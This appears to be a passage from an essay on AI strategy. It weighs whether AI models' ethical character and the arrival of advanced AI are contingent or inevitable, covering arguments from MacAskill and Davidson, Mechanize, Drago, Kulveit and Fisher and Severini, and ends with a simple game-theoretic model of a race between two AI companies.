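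MacAskill and Davidson accept that such pressures narrow the range, but note that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in meaningful ways. Those differences are weak evidence about a future in which much more is at stake. Their stronger argument is that constitutional crises are so rare that companies get almost no market feedback on how their models would behave in one, and adopting a better rule for such cases might lose them almost no business. Poor feedback is also one of the more plausible reasons norms vary more than tools do, so this part of a model's character may be about as contingent as a norm.

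Early choices may also affect later ones. MacAskill and Davidson think the public could come to expect AI systems to have ethical commitments, or to see them as tools that should do anything legal, and that companies would then build what people expected. In May 2026, Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* raised the possibility that the behaviour of current models also carries over into future ones by default. If it does, a paragraph written for today's models could matter long after people have stopped using those models.

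### Is AI itself inevitable?

The 2025 essay in which the company Mechanize cited Cortés and the Aztecs as evidence for technological determinism was mainly about AI. Its founders argue that somebody will build AI systems that replace workers entirely, because these will be more useful than systems that only assist workers. They say the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. They estimate that the computing power needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. They accept that people can restrain a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but argue that people cannot restrain one that offers a unique advantage, such as nuclear weapons.

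Drago replies that people have often changed the order in which technologies arrive. Governments subsidized wind and solar power for years before they could compete with coal. He thinks AI itself came early because of choices that weren't obviously profitable. Google published the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors. He wants developers to build AI that makes workers more productive before others build AI that replaces them. He warns that once enough people have lost their jobs, they will be unable to afford the tools that would have kept them employed.

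Drago's examples show that people can affect when a technology arrives, but not that they can keep a very useful one out of the world forever. Mechanize's founders concede the first point, writing that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive, a five-year delay could determine whether a safety method is ready for it. And if AI systems do follow within two years of the necessary hardware, safety researchers have very little time to spare.

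Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that determinists treat humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent. A civilization that got better at making joint decisions could choose among technologies in ways ours can't. He describes a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build AI that makes human labour worthless. He hasn't shown that the people building coordination tools can win, but competing states in the past mostly lacked such tools, so we can't infer from their history that these people will lose.

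*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that these disagreements are mostly about how history works. It divides commentators into transformationalists, who think AI will soon remake society, and skeptics, who don't. In the paper's view, the two camps differ over whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will keep accelerating. In its simple model of innovation, progress speeds up if new ideas outpace new bottlenecks and stagnates if the reverse is true. Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, and the skeptics' position has become harder to defend since. But their main point still holds, because better models don't settle whether technological history could have gone differently.

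Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. A company that races alone gets 2, and one that slows down alone gets 0. A company should slow down only if it thinks the other has more than a 50% chance of doing so. With the same technology, both race if they put that chance at 40%, and both slow down if they put it at 60%. But if racing alone is worth 4, for example because the winner takes the whole market, each company does better to race whatever it expects the other to do. Trust is then not enough, and slowing down requires an enforceable agreement.
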